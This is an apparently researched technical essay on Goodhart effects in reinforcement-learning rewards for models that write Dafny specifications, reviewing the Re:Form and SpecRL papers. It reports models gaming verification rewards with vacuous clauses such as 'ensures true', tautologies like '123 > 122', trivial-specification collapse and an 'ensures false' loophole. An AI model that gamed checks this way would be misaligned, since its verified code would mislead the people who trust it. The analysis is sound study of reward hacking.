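# Goodhart effects of specification-quality rewards in training models to write verified code

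## What a specification is, how it is scored and how a score becomes a training target

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a written statement of how the program must behave. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification on every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. This stronger guarantee takes a good deal of labour. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write specifications for fifty beginner-level programs.

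Language models can now do much of the work of writing verified code, and in many recent systems the model writes the specification as well as the proof. A model can therefore prove its code correct against a specification so loose that the proof is worthless. For this reason, researchers who train such models want to score the specification too, and training then pushes that score up. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target, gives some reason to doubt that the specifications improve along with the score.

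### One program, three specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a small Dafny method, `Max`, as its running example. `Max` returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. The listing rewrites the paper's loop more compactly and adds one line, the invariant `m in a[..]`.

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
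  // the specification goes here
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  m := a[0];
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant m in a[..]
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

A Dafny specification consists of a precondition, written in `requires` clauses, and a postcondition, written in `ensures` clauses. The precondition defines which inputs the specification covers, and the postcondition is what the outputs must satisfy for all of those inputs. The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. Each gives a fact that holds on every pass through the loop, so that the verifier can reason about the loop without running it. Dafny translates the code, specification and invariants into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a kind of automatic theorem prover.

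Here are three specifications for the method.

```
// vacuous
ensures true

// weak
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]

// exact
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
ensures a.Length > 0  ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

Every program satisfies the vacuous specification. The weak one requires the result to be at least as large as every element, so for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it allows both 5 and 100. The exact one also requires the result to occur in the array, and it defines the answer for an empty array. `Max` satisfies all three, and with suitable invariants the verifier will accept it under any of them.

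None of the three has a `requires` clause, so each covers every array. Huang and colleagues' weak version also has `requires a.Length > 0`, so it doesn't describe how the method behaves on empty arrays. An extreme precondition can make a specification vacuous by itself. For example, `requires false` allows no input, so there is nothing to prove.

A weak specification, unlike an exact one, limits what Dafny can prove about code that calls the method. When another method calls `Max`, Dafny verifies the caller against the specification of `Max` and ignores its code. If the caller then looks up the position of the largest element, the proof requires that the returned value occur in the array. Dafny cannot prove this from the weak specification, even though the code always returns an element of the array when the array is non-empty.

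### Soundness and completeness

Specifications are easier to compare as sets of input-output pairs. `Max` is deterministic, so the program $P$ has one output for each input, and these pairs form a set $B(P)$, the behaviours the program has. A specification $S$ with precondition Pre and postcondition Post allows a pair $(x, y)$ whenever

$$\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, y)$$

is true, and the allowed pairs form a set $B(S)$. An implication with a false left-hand side counts as true, which is why an unsatisfiable precondition allows everything. Huang and colleagues define two properties on these sets:

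$$\text{soundness: } B(P) \subseteq B(S) \qquad\qquad \text{completeness: } B(S) \subseteq B(P)$$

A specification is sound if every behaviour of the program satisfies it, and complete if it rules out every behaviour the program cannot produce. For `Max`, a few pairs are enough to distinguish the three specifications.

| Input | Output | Does `Max` produce it? | Vacuous | Weak | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
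| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | yes | allows | allows | allows |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | no | allows | rules out | rules out |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | no | allows | allows | rules out |
| [ ] | -1 | yes | allows | allows | allows |
| [ ] | 99 | no | allows | allows | rules out |

All three are sound, but only the exact one is complete. The table also roughly shows each specification's strength, or how much it rules out.

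A verifier checks only soundness, meaning that every execution from an allowed input ends in an allowed output. The postcondition `ensures true` makes this trivial because it allows every output. An ordinary verification run doesn't check completeness, which is whether the specification rules out outputs that the program never produces. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a specification that constrains almost nothing therefore passes as easily as a precise one. Programmers often want a specification looser than the code so that they can change the code later without breaking its callers, and a verifier that required completeness would get in their way. Accepting loose specifications is therefore not a defect in verifiers, but it becomes a problem when someone treats acceptance as a grade for the specification.

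Papers differ in how they use "sound" and "complete". *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, calls a specification sound when it is at least as strong as a reference and complete when it is at least as weak, which is the reverse of the usage above.

### Fit to the code and fit to the intent

Both inclusions compare the specification with the code, and the code may be wrong. Suppose the loop in `Max` stopped one element early. An exact specification of that program would describe a maximum that ignores the last element of any array with more than one element. The verifier would accept this specification, and it would be sound and complete, even though it describes the buggy behavior as correct.

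A user's intent is usually written down only in ordinary language, if at all. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which returns [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which returns [1, 3, 4]. Both readings can be specified exactly, and a theorem prover cannot determine which one the user meant. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy when the benchmark task was to drop the repeated numbers entirely.

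Only the user can finally settle whether a specification matches their intent, so any automatic measure of that match needs a proxy. Lahiri uses a set of tests. By this measure, a specification is sound if it accepts the expected outputs, and its completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. Human review is also an imperfect proxy. For example, reviewers had labelled as strong a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required the returned elements to be distinct and to occur in both arrays, but it did not require the method to return all the shared elements, so an empty result satisfied it. Lahiri's altered outputs exposed the gap, and the specification scored 0.6 for completeness.

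### Five kinds of score

Proof success is the share of a model's outputs that the verifier accepts. A test score counts how many correct input-output pairs a specification accepts, how many wrong ones it rejects, or both. SpecRL rewards specifications for rejecting wrong outputs, and *AuXSpec* (2026) also trains models on the results of executed tests. A mutation score, in the definition that *KBSpec* (2026) adopts, is the share of programs that fail verification against the specification after a tool makes small changes to the original program. An equivalence score is based on a proof that the generated specification and a reference specification imply each other. A model judge is a language model that grades how well the specification matches the request.

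Proof success measures a specification's soundness relative to the code, and mutation measures its strength relative to the code. Equivalence compares the specification with the reference. Tests can check it against either the code or the intent, depending on where the expected outputs come from. SpecRL gets them by running the program, so if the program has a bug, the wrong output is treated as correct. A judge evaluates the specification against the intent directly, but the only assurance is the judge's own reading.

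These measures disagree considerably on the same material. Wang and colleagues applied several of them to 13,716 files that five language models had written for 762 tasks. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks (for vacuity, behaviour on tests and agreement with the reference) without a flag. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Among accepted files that passed the tests, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The true share may be higher, since a failed proof attempt does not establish a difference. The reference can also be wrong. Reviewers found 36 candidate defects among 61 reference specifications that an initial screening had picked out. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) concludes that a single "verified" percentage merges three properties that do not always occur together: acceptance by the verifier, a formal link between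 specification and code, and faithfulness of meaning.

### How a score steers a model

In reinforcement learning a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. SpecRL and Re:Form both use a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method it replaced needs a second model, trained alongside the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the yardstick. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

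$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Further terms limit the size of each change and penalise drift away from a fixed copy of the model. DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers per question; SpecRL draws eight and Re:Form four.

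This example compares two reward schemes on a group of four answers to a request to annotate `Max`. Three answers verify, one each with the vacuous, the weak and the exact specification. The fourth also has the exact specification, but the verifier rejects it because it omits the invariant `m in a[..]`, which its proof needs. The first scheme, proof success, gives an accepted answer 1 and a rejected one 0. The second, invented for this example, gives an accepted answer 0.5, plus up to 0.5 according to how many of the three impossible pairs in the earlier table its specification rules out.

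| Answer | Reward, proof success | Advantage | Reward, with strength | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, proof fails | 0 | -1.73 | 0 | -1.50 |
| Vacuous | 1 | +0.58 | 0.50 | -0.12 |
| Weak | 1 | +0.58 | 0.67 | +0.35 |
| Exact, proof succeeds | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +1.27 |

A reward for proof success alone reinforces a vacuous answer as much as the best one. It discourages only ambitious specifications with unfinished proofs. Detailed specifications are harder to prove than loose ones, so they fail more often, and over many groups the model drifts toward loose specifications even though no comparison between two accepted answers favours them. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a vacuous specification that verifies can outscore a meaningful attempt that does not. Once the reward also includes specification strength, the vacuous answer scores below its group's average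 and the update makes it less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward. Suppose all four answers verify and a slightly uneven score gives them 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The advantages are -0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the last, the same as for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A 0.02 difference caused by a quirk of the score can therefore affect the update as much as the difference between failure and success, provided nothing else in the group varies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow when the rewards in a group are close together, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) counts the resulting unequal weight on different questions as a bias of the method. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. So as nearly all of a model's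 answers come to verify, proof success stops contributing, and whatever else in the reward still varies determines the direction of training.

### Goodhart's law and the evidence for it

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

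Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a training reward to an exam. Marks reflect knowledge reasonably well until the incentive to score highly becomes strong enough that students cheat. Similarly, a reward is a proxy for the true objective. Optimising the proxy tends to improve both at first, but past some point the true objective can get worse while the proxy keeps improving. In a large set of small artificial decision problems with known true rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with language models by Gao and colleagues, which found the same rise and decline when a fixed "gold" scoring model stood in for human judges.

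How much harm optimizing a measure does depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error term. If the errors are normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law appears. If large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, the highest scores correspond to lower values of the goal, and optimizing the measure further does harm.

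Evidence of a Goodhart effect for specifications would be a training run in which the score used as the reward rises while an independent measure of the same quality stalls or falls. If the reward comes from generated tests, a second batch from the same generator is a poor independent measure, because it is likely to share the first batch's gaps, and the score on it would rise along with the reward.

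An experiment outside program verification comes close to the ideal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where software can compute exactly which features of a request determined the outcome. One of their rewards checked only whether the features the model cited were sufficient to fix the decision. The model learned to cite unnecessary features, and one explanation from late in training cited eight when three were enough. The score used as the reward ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on held-out cases. Training the same model on the exact score instead brought that score to 0.871, averaged over two runs, so further training alone does not explain the fall. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.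 Training on a language-model judge's scores, which were also imperfect, did no harm in the same experiment because the judge's errors left the ranking of answers largely intact.

An independent score that stays flat during training is harder to interpret than one that falls. Another of Arunkumar and colleagues' rewards checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It reached its maximum almost at once, and the model received no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps. The exact score, which was independent of this reward, finished at 0.714, roughly where it had begun. It stayed flat because the reward was saturated, not because the model had gamed it. Distinguishing saturation from gaming requires inspecting the outputs or doing a comparison run with a different reward.

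In Re:Form, when Yan and colleagues rewarded only code that compiled and verified, the verification rate rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling, and some outputs contained trivial specifications. Adding a reward for specification strength stopped the decline.

Wang and colleagues' figures do not meet this standard. They show how many accepted specifications are poor at one moment, but showing an effect of the target would require a second measurement after training on acceptance. An argument from a score's definition is also insufficient. The clause `requires false` certainly satisfies a verifier, but whether a model would learn to write it during training depends on what the model tries and on the rest of the reward. SpecRL gives zero reward to any answer containing that clause, so its main runs cannot show whether the model would have settled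 on it.

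## Re:Form: rewarding proof success and strength relative to a reference

Re:Form (Yan et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) trains the same models on the same programs, first with a reward for proof success and then with an added reward for specification strength. A claim of a Goodhart effect requires this comparison.

### The task and the reference specifications

The model receives a Dafny program without specifications or invariants and returns the whole program with both added. Yan and colleagues used openly available Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 annotated programs, mainly to teach it Dafny's syntax, and then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,500. They kept 512 programs from the same source for evaluation.

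The reference specifications were machine-written. Most of the programs began as Python code, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated into Dafny and annotated. When Dafny rejected a program, the pipeline sent Claude the error messages and asked for a repair, up to ten times, then discarded the program if it still failed. Claude could repair a program by deleting the clause that Dafny could not prove, so this process favored loose specifications, much as a reward for proof success does.

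### Rewarding proof success alone

The first reward scheme gave a syntax reward for output that compiles and a verification reward for programs that the verifier accepts. Yan and colleagues also tracked the specification superiority rate, which this scheme did not reward. This rate is the share of outputs whose specification is at least as strong as the reference, so despite its name it includes specifications that only equal the reference.

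During training with this scheme, proof success rose steeply while the superiority rate kept falling. The next table gives the results, in per cent, for one output on each of the 512 evaluation programs. "Proof reward" is the scheme just described, and "subset reward" is the same scheme with an added reward for strength.

| Model | Proof success: fine-tuned | Proof reward | Subset reward | Superiority: fine-tuned | Proof reward | Subset reward |
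|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 | 92.8 | 65.8 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 55.3 |

These figures qualify the decline. At every size, the model trained on proof success has a slightly higher superiority rate than the fine-tuned model. The fall that Yan and colleagues describe is thus a fall along the training curve, and in the tabulated results it does not take the models below their fine-tuned level. (The 0.5B row is a loose comparison, because reinforcement learning at that size started from a model distilled from a larger one.)

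The quality of the accepted programs fell after training on proof success. Yan and colleagues' grouping of outputs treats superior specifications as a subset of the verified ones. On that reading, the share of accepted programs that matched or exceeded the reference fell from 54% to 40% for the fine-tuned 14B model and from 55% to 36% for the 3B model. The 14B model gained 29.7 percentage points in proof success but only 3.1 in superiority, so using the verification rate to measure progress would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

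Dafny accepts a method only if it can prove every postcondition clause. If it can prove clauses A and B together, it can usually prove A alone, but the reverse does not hold. Deleting a clause therefore rarely lowers the reward and sometimes raises it. Suppose a model writes three clauses and has an independent 80% chance of supplying a workable proof for each. The full specification then verifies about 51% of the time, while a specification with only one of the clauses verifies 80% of the time. The exception is a method that other methods in the program call, since their proofs may depend on the deleted clause.

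One example of this result in the paper is `findPrincess`, a method that scans a square grid for the character `p` and returns its coordinates, or (-1, -1) if the grid has none. The reference specification covers only grids that contain a `p` and requires the returned cell to lie in the grid and hold a `p`. The model trained on proof success wrote a specification whose only requirement was that each coordinate be at least -1 and less than the grid's width. A method that always returned (0, 0) would satisfy it. This specification is also easy to prove because the loop bounds imply it, whereas the reference needs Dafny to reason about the contents of the grid.

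Other outputs contained clauses with no content at all. A constructor for a game board came with these postconditions, among others:

```
ensures -1.111 == -1.111
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures 123 > 122
```

None of them mentions the board. A less obvious case is a method that converts an arithmetic expression into another notation, where one clause requires `rpn[i].Number? || true` for every element of the output sequence `rpn`. The first half checks that the element is a number, but `|| true` makes the clause true of any element. Another clause, `|rpn| >= 0`, requires the sequence's length not to be negative, which is true of every sequence.

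A reward for proof success gives a model no reason to add such clauses, since an empty specification would earn as much. Fine-tuning may explain them. The programs translated from Python carry about 17 lines of specification and invariants each, and a model that has learned to write long lists can keep doing so without risk by filling them with tautologies. Yan and colleagues do not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, counting clauses would be a poor check on specification quality.

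### The subset reward

To counter the drift, Yan and colleagues added a third part to the reward, which they call the subset reward. Dafny has to prove two implications, in which "ref" marks the reference and "gen" the generated specification:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{gen}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

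The precondition check requires the generated specification to cover every input that the reference covers. The postcondition check requires that, on those inputs, the generated specification allow only outputs that the reference allows. The reward gives no partial credit.

Suppose the reference is the weak specification of `Max` from the previous section, which requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. If the model writes the exact specification, the precondition check passes trivially because neither specification restricts the input. The postcondition check also passes because the exact specification contains the weak one's only clause. If the model writes `ensures true`, the postcondition check fails because, for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output 3 satisfies `true` but is smaller than 5.

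If the model writes the weak postcondition with the precondition `requires a.Length > 0`, the postcondition check succeeds because the two postconditions are identical. The precondition check fails because the generated specification excludes the empty array, which the reference covers. The table gives the outcome for each pairing of the four specifications.

| Generated specification | Reference: vacuous | Reference: weak, non-empty arrays only | Reference: weak | Reference: exact |
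|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | reward | none | none | none |
| Weak, non-empty arrays only | none | reward | none | none |
| Weak | reward | reward | reward | none |
| Exact | reward | reward | reward | reward |

The reward distinguishes the exact specification from the weak one only when the reference is exact. With either weak reference, both specifications earn the full reward, and with a vacuous reference, even `ensures true` earns it.

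The two checks can also be stated in terms of the sets of allowed input-output pairs. Take any pair that the generated specification allows. If the input satisfies the reference's precondition, it also satisfies the generated one, so the output must satisfy the generated postcondition and therefore the reference's. If the input does not satisfy the reference's precondition, the reference allows every output. Either way the reference allows the pair, so $B(S_{\mathrm{gen}}) \subseteq B(S_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The verifier adds that the program's own behaviours lie inside the generated specification. An output that passes everything thus satisfies

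$$B(P) \subseteq B(S_{\mathrm{gen}}) \subseteq B(S_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reward is the same for all specifications between the lower limit, which the program sets, and the upper limit, which Claude's reference sets.

### Costs and gains

The subset reward stopped the decline and raised the superiority rate well above its fine-tuned level. Compared with training on proof success alone, the 14B model lost 6.7 points of proof success and gained 18.0 points of superiority. Yan and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for the largest model but not for the smallest. The 0.5B model lost 27.0 points of proof success and gained 9.4 points of superiority, plausibly because smaller models are less often able to write the proofs that stronger specifications need.

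The superiority rate is no longer an independent measure in these runs, because the reward now includes what it measures. Its rise shows that the models learned to pass the two checks on new programs, but doesn't by itself show that their specifications improved in ways the checks don't measure. The decline under the proof reward is better evidence about specification quality, because that reward didn't depend on the superiority rate.

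Yan and colleagues also inspected 115 failures of a 3B model trained with reinforcement learning. They classified 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and only four as trivial. Three of the trivial ones used `ensures true`. The example they show is a method that prints a sum and returns nothing, so a postcondition has little to describe. At least among these failures, plainly empty specifications had become rare, and partial ones were the larger problem.

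Some of the 60 weak cases may be artifacts of the measurement. Common errors in that group included comparison files that Dafny could not parse, so a specification could fail the check for a technical reason. The reference could also be flawed. In one case the program read weather data, and the reference required every value, including humidity and pressure, to be at least -273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The generated specification more sensibly required humidity and pressure to be non-negative, but it failed because it excluded inputs that the reference covered.

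The main configuration had two further terms, a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model and a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the model's choice of words. They were meant to increase variety and did not help single outputs. At 14B, the superiority rate was 53.9% with them and 55.3% without. With the entropy bonus, the chance that at least one of 128 outputs matched the reference rose above the fine-tuned model's, which the drift penalty alone did not achieve. The bonus also had a side effect that resembles reward hacking, in that about 80% of outputs continued after the program was complete, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning. A model can easily add randomness in this extra text, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus can encourage such text without producing more varied specifications.

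### Results on composed programs

All of these figures come from programs like those used in training. To test the models on harder programs, Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp, a benchmark in which each program chains together several functions from programming-contest problems. Specifications matter more here because the proofs of the calling functions depend on them. A language model again generated the references, and the benchmark includes only programs that Dafny accepted.

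On 300 of these programs, the best 14B model reached a proof success of 14.0% (42 programs accepted), compared with 8.3% (25) after fine-tuning alone. Its superiority rate, the share of programs at least as strong as the reference, was 7.7% (23 programs), compared with 4.7% (14). The relative gain in superiority of nearly two thirds therefore comes from nine programs.

On unfamiliar programs, the share of accepted programs that matched the reference barely changed, from 14 of 25 before reinforcement learning to 23 of 42 after it (about 55% both times). Training with the subset reward made the model succeed more often on these programs, but it did not make the accepted specifications more likely to match the reference. The proof reward did worse on familiar programs, where that share fell by 14 points at the same model size.

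### Training without the verification reward

Yan and colleagues also trained a variant, mainly at 3B, on the syntax and subset rewards without the verification reward. Its proof success was modestly lower than the main model's but above the fine-tuned model's, and its superiority rate was comparable.

As formulas, the two checks leave an obvious loophole because neither mentions the code. The specification `ensures false` passes both against any reference, since it has no precondition and a false statement implies every postcondition. No program that returns a result can satisfy it, so a model that exploited the loophole would lose nearly all its proof success. This did not happen, perhaps because of how Yan and colleagues run the checks. They insert the comparison clauses into the program and run Dafny on the result. If Dafny has to accept the whole file, a failed proof also loses the subset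 reward, so that reward depends on verification even though verification is not rewarded separately. Alternatively, the model may never have tried such a specification often enough for training to reinforce it.

This variant also produced more novel postconditions. Re:Form counts a postcondition as novel if it rules out something that the combined postconditions from 128 outputs of the fine-tuned model allow, so rephrased clauses and tautologies don't count. About 8% of programs had at least one novel postcondition among 128 outputs from the main model, compared with more than 17% for the variant. The verification reward seems to discourage the model from trying unusual clauses, as one would expect if such clauses often fail verification.

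Some of the difference between 8% and 17%, however, may come from false postconditions. As defined, the novelty test compares postconditions with one another, not with the code, so a false postcondition can count as novel if it rules out outputs that earlier ones allowed. A model under less pressure to produce provable clauses would probably write more false ones.

### Whether the reference limits quality

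Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on a reference specification, but they argue that the reference is "not a supervision signal", because the model can and does write stronger specifications than Claude's. Training the model to imitate the reference would tie it to the reference's wording and gaps, while the subset reward accepts any specification that is at least as strong.

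Yan and colleagues are right that the reward permits better specifications. In one example, the method `ApplyFading` multiplies each number in a sequence by a factor. After reinforcement learning, a model wrote a postcondition giving the exact value of each result, which none of the fine-tuned model's 128 outputs had included. Yan and colleagues mark the corresponding loop invariant as absent from the reference too.

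Re:Form's second example is less convincing. For `findPrincess`, it presents the output of the model trained with the subset reward as strictly stronger than the reference, because it also describes grids without a `p`. The printed specification has two clauses. If both coordinates are -1, the grid contains no `p`, and if neither is -1, the cell they identify lies in the grid and contains a `p`. Neither clause constrains the output (-1, 0). The specification therefore allows that output for a grid that contains a `p`, which the reference forbids, so as printed it is not stronger and the postcondition check should fail. The printed preconditions also omit the length of each row, so Dafny cannot show that the method reads only cells that exist.

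The subset reward sets a minimum specification strength for each program but gives the model no incentive to exceed it. Suppose the reference for `Max` is the weak specification, and the model can prove the weak version in nine attempts out of ten but the exact version in only six. Each version receives the full reward when its proof succeeds, so the weak one earns more on average and training favours it. Once a specification matches its reference, the incentive is the same as under proof success alone, which is to leave out any further clause that might fail. Huang and colleagues later found a case of this kind, a method called `findItem`, with a retrained version of the reward.

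How much this matters depends on how often the references are weak, which Yan and colleagues do not report. Their examples give some cause for concern. The `findPrincess` reference, for instance, leaves out every grid without a `p`, although the code handles such grids. More generally, the pipeline selected references because Dafny accepted them. The superiority rate cannot reveal the problem, since it counts a specification that equals a weak reference the same as one that improves on it. Novelty cannot reveal it either, because it measures improvement over the fine-tuned model, not over Claude.

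Specifications can still exceed their references without a direct incentive. If most references are reasonably strong, training rewards the model for writing detailed postconditions, and it may then also write them for programs whose references are weak. That would explain `ApplyFading`. The result would then depend on the average quality of the references, and a dataset of mostly weak ones would train the model to write less detailed postconditions.

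Specifications have a natural order from weaker to stronger, so Yan and colleagues suggest that a stronger specification the model discovers could replace the original reference, raising the minimum as training goes on. The replacement would have to pass the verifier as well as the two checks, since otherwise `ensures false` could become the reference and no provable specification would ever match it. Even with that safeguard, the minimum rises only when the model happens to write a specification stronger than the reward requires.

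## SpecRL: rewarding specifications for rejecting wrong outputs

The strength reward in Re:Form, by Yan and colleagues, gives a model nothing extra for exceeding the reference specification. SpecRL, by Huang and colleagues, collects wrong outputs for each program and rewards a specification according to the share it rejects, instead of comparing it with the reference. A specification that already beats the reference can therefore earn more by rejecting more wrong outputs, and a mediocre one earns partial credit. The task, annotating an existing Dafny program, is nearly the same as in Re:Form.

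### How a spectest works

Huang and colleagues call their negative tests spectests and prepare a fixed set for each program before training begins. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, generates varied inputs, and running the program on them gives the real outputs. DeepSeek-V3 then changes an output to something the program does not return. To test a specification, the pipeline copies its clauses into a small function, `SpecCheck`, which computes $\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, y)$ for a concrete input $x$ and output $y$. The specification passes the spectest if `SpecCheck` is false for the input and its altered output.

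Here is a renamed version of one of the paper's tests for `Max`. It checks the paper's weak specification, which covers only non-empty arrays.

```
predicate SpecCheck(a: array<nat>, m: int)
  reads a
{
  a.Length > 0 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
}

method {:test} RejectsHundred() {
  var numbers := new nat[] [3, 1, 4, 1, 5];
  var result := Max(numbers);   // the real output, 5
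  result := 100;                // the altered output
  expect !SpecCheck(numbers, result);
}
```

The test fails because 100 is at least as large as every element, so the specification allows it. The paper has four tests for `Max`. Three use this array, with the outputs 14 (the sum of the elements), 100 and 3, and the fourth uses the empty array with the output 99. The table scores five specifications on these tests.

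| Specification | 14 | 100 | 3 | 99 for [ ] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays longer than 1: result is at least 0 | allows | allows | allows | allows | 0/4 |
| Non-empty arrays: result is at least every element (weak) | allows | allows | rejects | allows | 1/4 |
| Non-empty arrays: result is an element | rejects | rejects | allows | allows | 2/4 |
| Non-empty arrays: both conditions | rejects | rejects | rejects | allows | 3/4 |
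| Exact | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4/4 |

The second and third specifications show how much the score depends on the choice of tests. Neither implies the other, so a logical comparison cannot rank them. The third scores higher only because two of the four wrong outputs happen to lie outside the array. With two outputs like 3 and one like 100, the second would score higher.

The last test catches specifications that exclude the empty array, since a specification cannot reject any output for an input it excludes. Huang and colleagues look for inputs outside the precondition of the specification that came with the program.

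SpecRL also tries to make each set of tests harder. GPT-5.1 reads the existing tests and the original specification, then describes wrong behaviours that might still get through, such as a missing boundary case. The pipeline writes a new set of tests and keeps whichever set has the lower rejection rate under the original specification. Training treats a higher rejection rate as the sign of a better specification, but the tests were chosen to lower that rate for the original specifications, so their low scores are partly by design.

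Instead of running `SpecCheck`, one could ask the verifier to prove that the specification rejects each pair. On ten sampled programs this took 7.7 seconds on average, compared with just under one second for running the tests, and on programs composed of several functions it was about 14 times slower. However, Dafny cannot run the tests on every specification, because some clauses quantify over infinitely many values or use functions that exist only for proofs. Huang and colleagues kept only programs for which they could build a working check, and a model that writes a non-executable clause during training presumably cannot collect the spectest reward for it. The reward would then favour clauses that Dafny can execute over equally informative ones that it can't.

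"Wrong" here means only that the program does not return the output, so if a task has several correct answers, a spectest can count a valid alternative as wrong. Mutation scores have the same problem.

### The reward and its safeguards

An output earns 0.05 if it contains a Dafny file that the scoring program can extract, another 0.15 if the file compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. The remaining 0.50 is multiplied by the share of spectests that the specification rejects. An output that fails one stage gets nothing for the later ones, so only a program that the verifier accepts can earn the spectest reward. An accepted program with the weak specification of `Max` earns 0.625, and one with the exact specification earns 1.

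*SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which language-model agents write specifications for C programs, applies the same rule outside training. It assesses a specification's strength only after verification. The paper's reason is that strength means little if the specification is incorrect.

SpecRL has two safeguards that set the whole reward to zero. The first applies when an output changes the program's code or signature, or contains `assume` statements, which tell Dafny to take something as true without proof. The second applies to trivial specifications such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` and `requires false`. Huang and colleagues report that without the second safeguard, the model quickly collapses into writing trivial specifications. They give no figures, but this is a direct observation of reward hacking, and it happened even though the reward already included spectests.

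The weights make the collapse unsurprising. A verified program with `ensures true` rejects no wrong outputs but still earns 0.50. Suppose such programs verify 95% of the time, with the rest failing Dafny's checks that loops terminate and array indices stay in bounds. A compiling output with this specification then earns 0.485 on average. SpecRL started from the fine-tuned models that Yan and colleagues released, and on their evaluation programs about 49% of the 1.5B model's compiling outputs verified. If the specifications in the verified outputs rejected half the spectests, that model's compiling outputs would average about 0.47. So at the start of training, an empty specification could earn a slightly higher reward than an honest attempt.

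A vacuous clause that the safeguard missed would restore the same incentive. These clauses can take many forms, as earlier examples such as `|rpn| >= 0` show. SpecRL's completeness scores rose during training, so its models did not generally resort to vacuous clauses.

### When a stronger specification pays

A more common temptation than writing nothing is to write something easier to prove. Let $p$ be the chance that a compiling output verifies and $s$ the share of spectests its specification rejects. Its expected reward is

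$$0.20 + p\,(0.30 + 0.50\,s)$$

Suppose the weak specification of `Max` verifies 95% of the time. It rejects one of the four tests, so its expected reward is $0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.425 \approx 0.604$. The exact specification rejects all four, so its expected reward is $0.20 + 0.80\,p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model proves it. The weak specification has the higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 0.505.

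The 0.20 for extraction and compilation cancels out of this comparison. If $v$ is the weight on verification and $c$ the weight on spectests, a full-strength specification breaks even when its chance of verifying is

$$p^{*} = p_w\,\frac{v + c\,s_w}{v + c}$$

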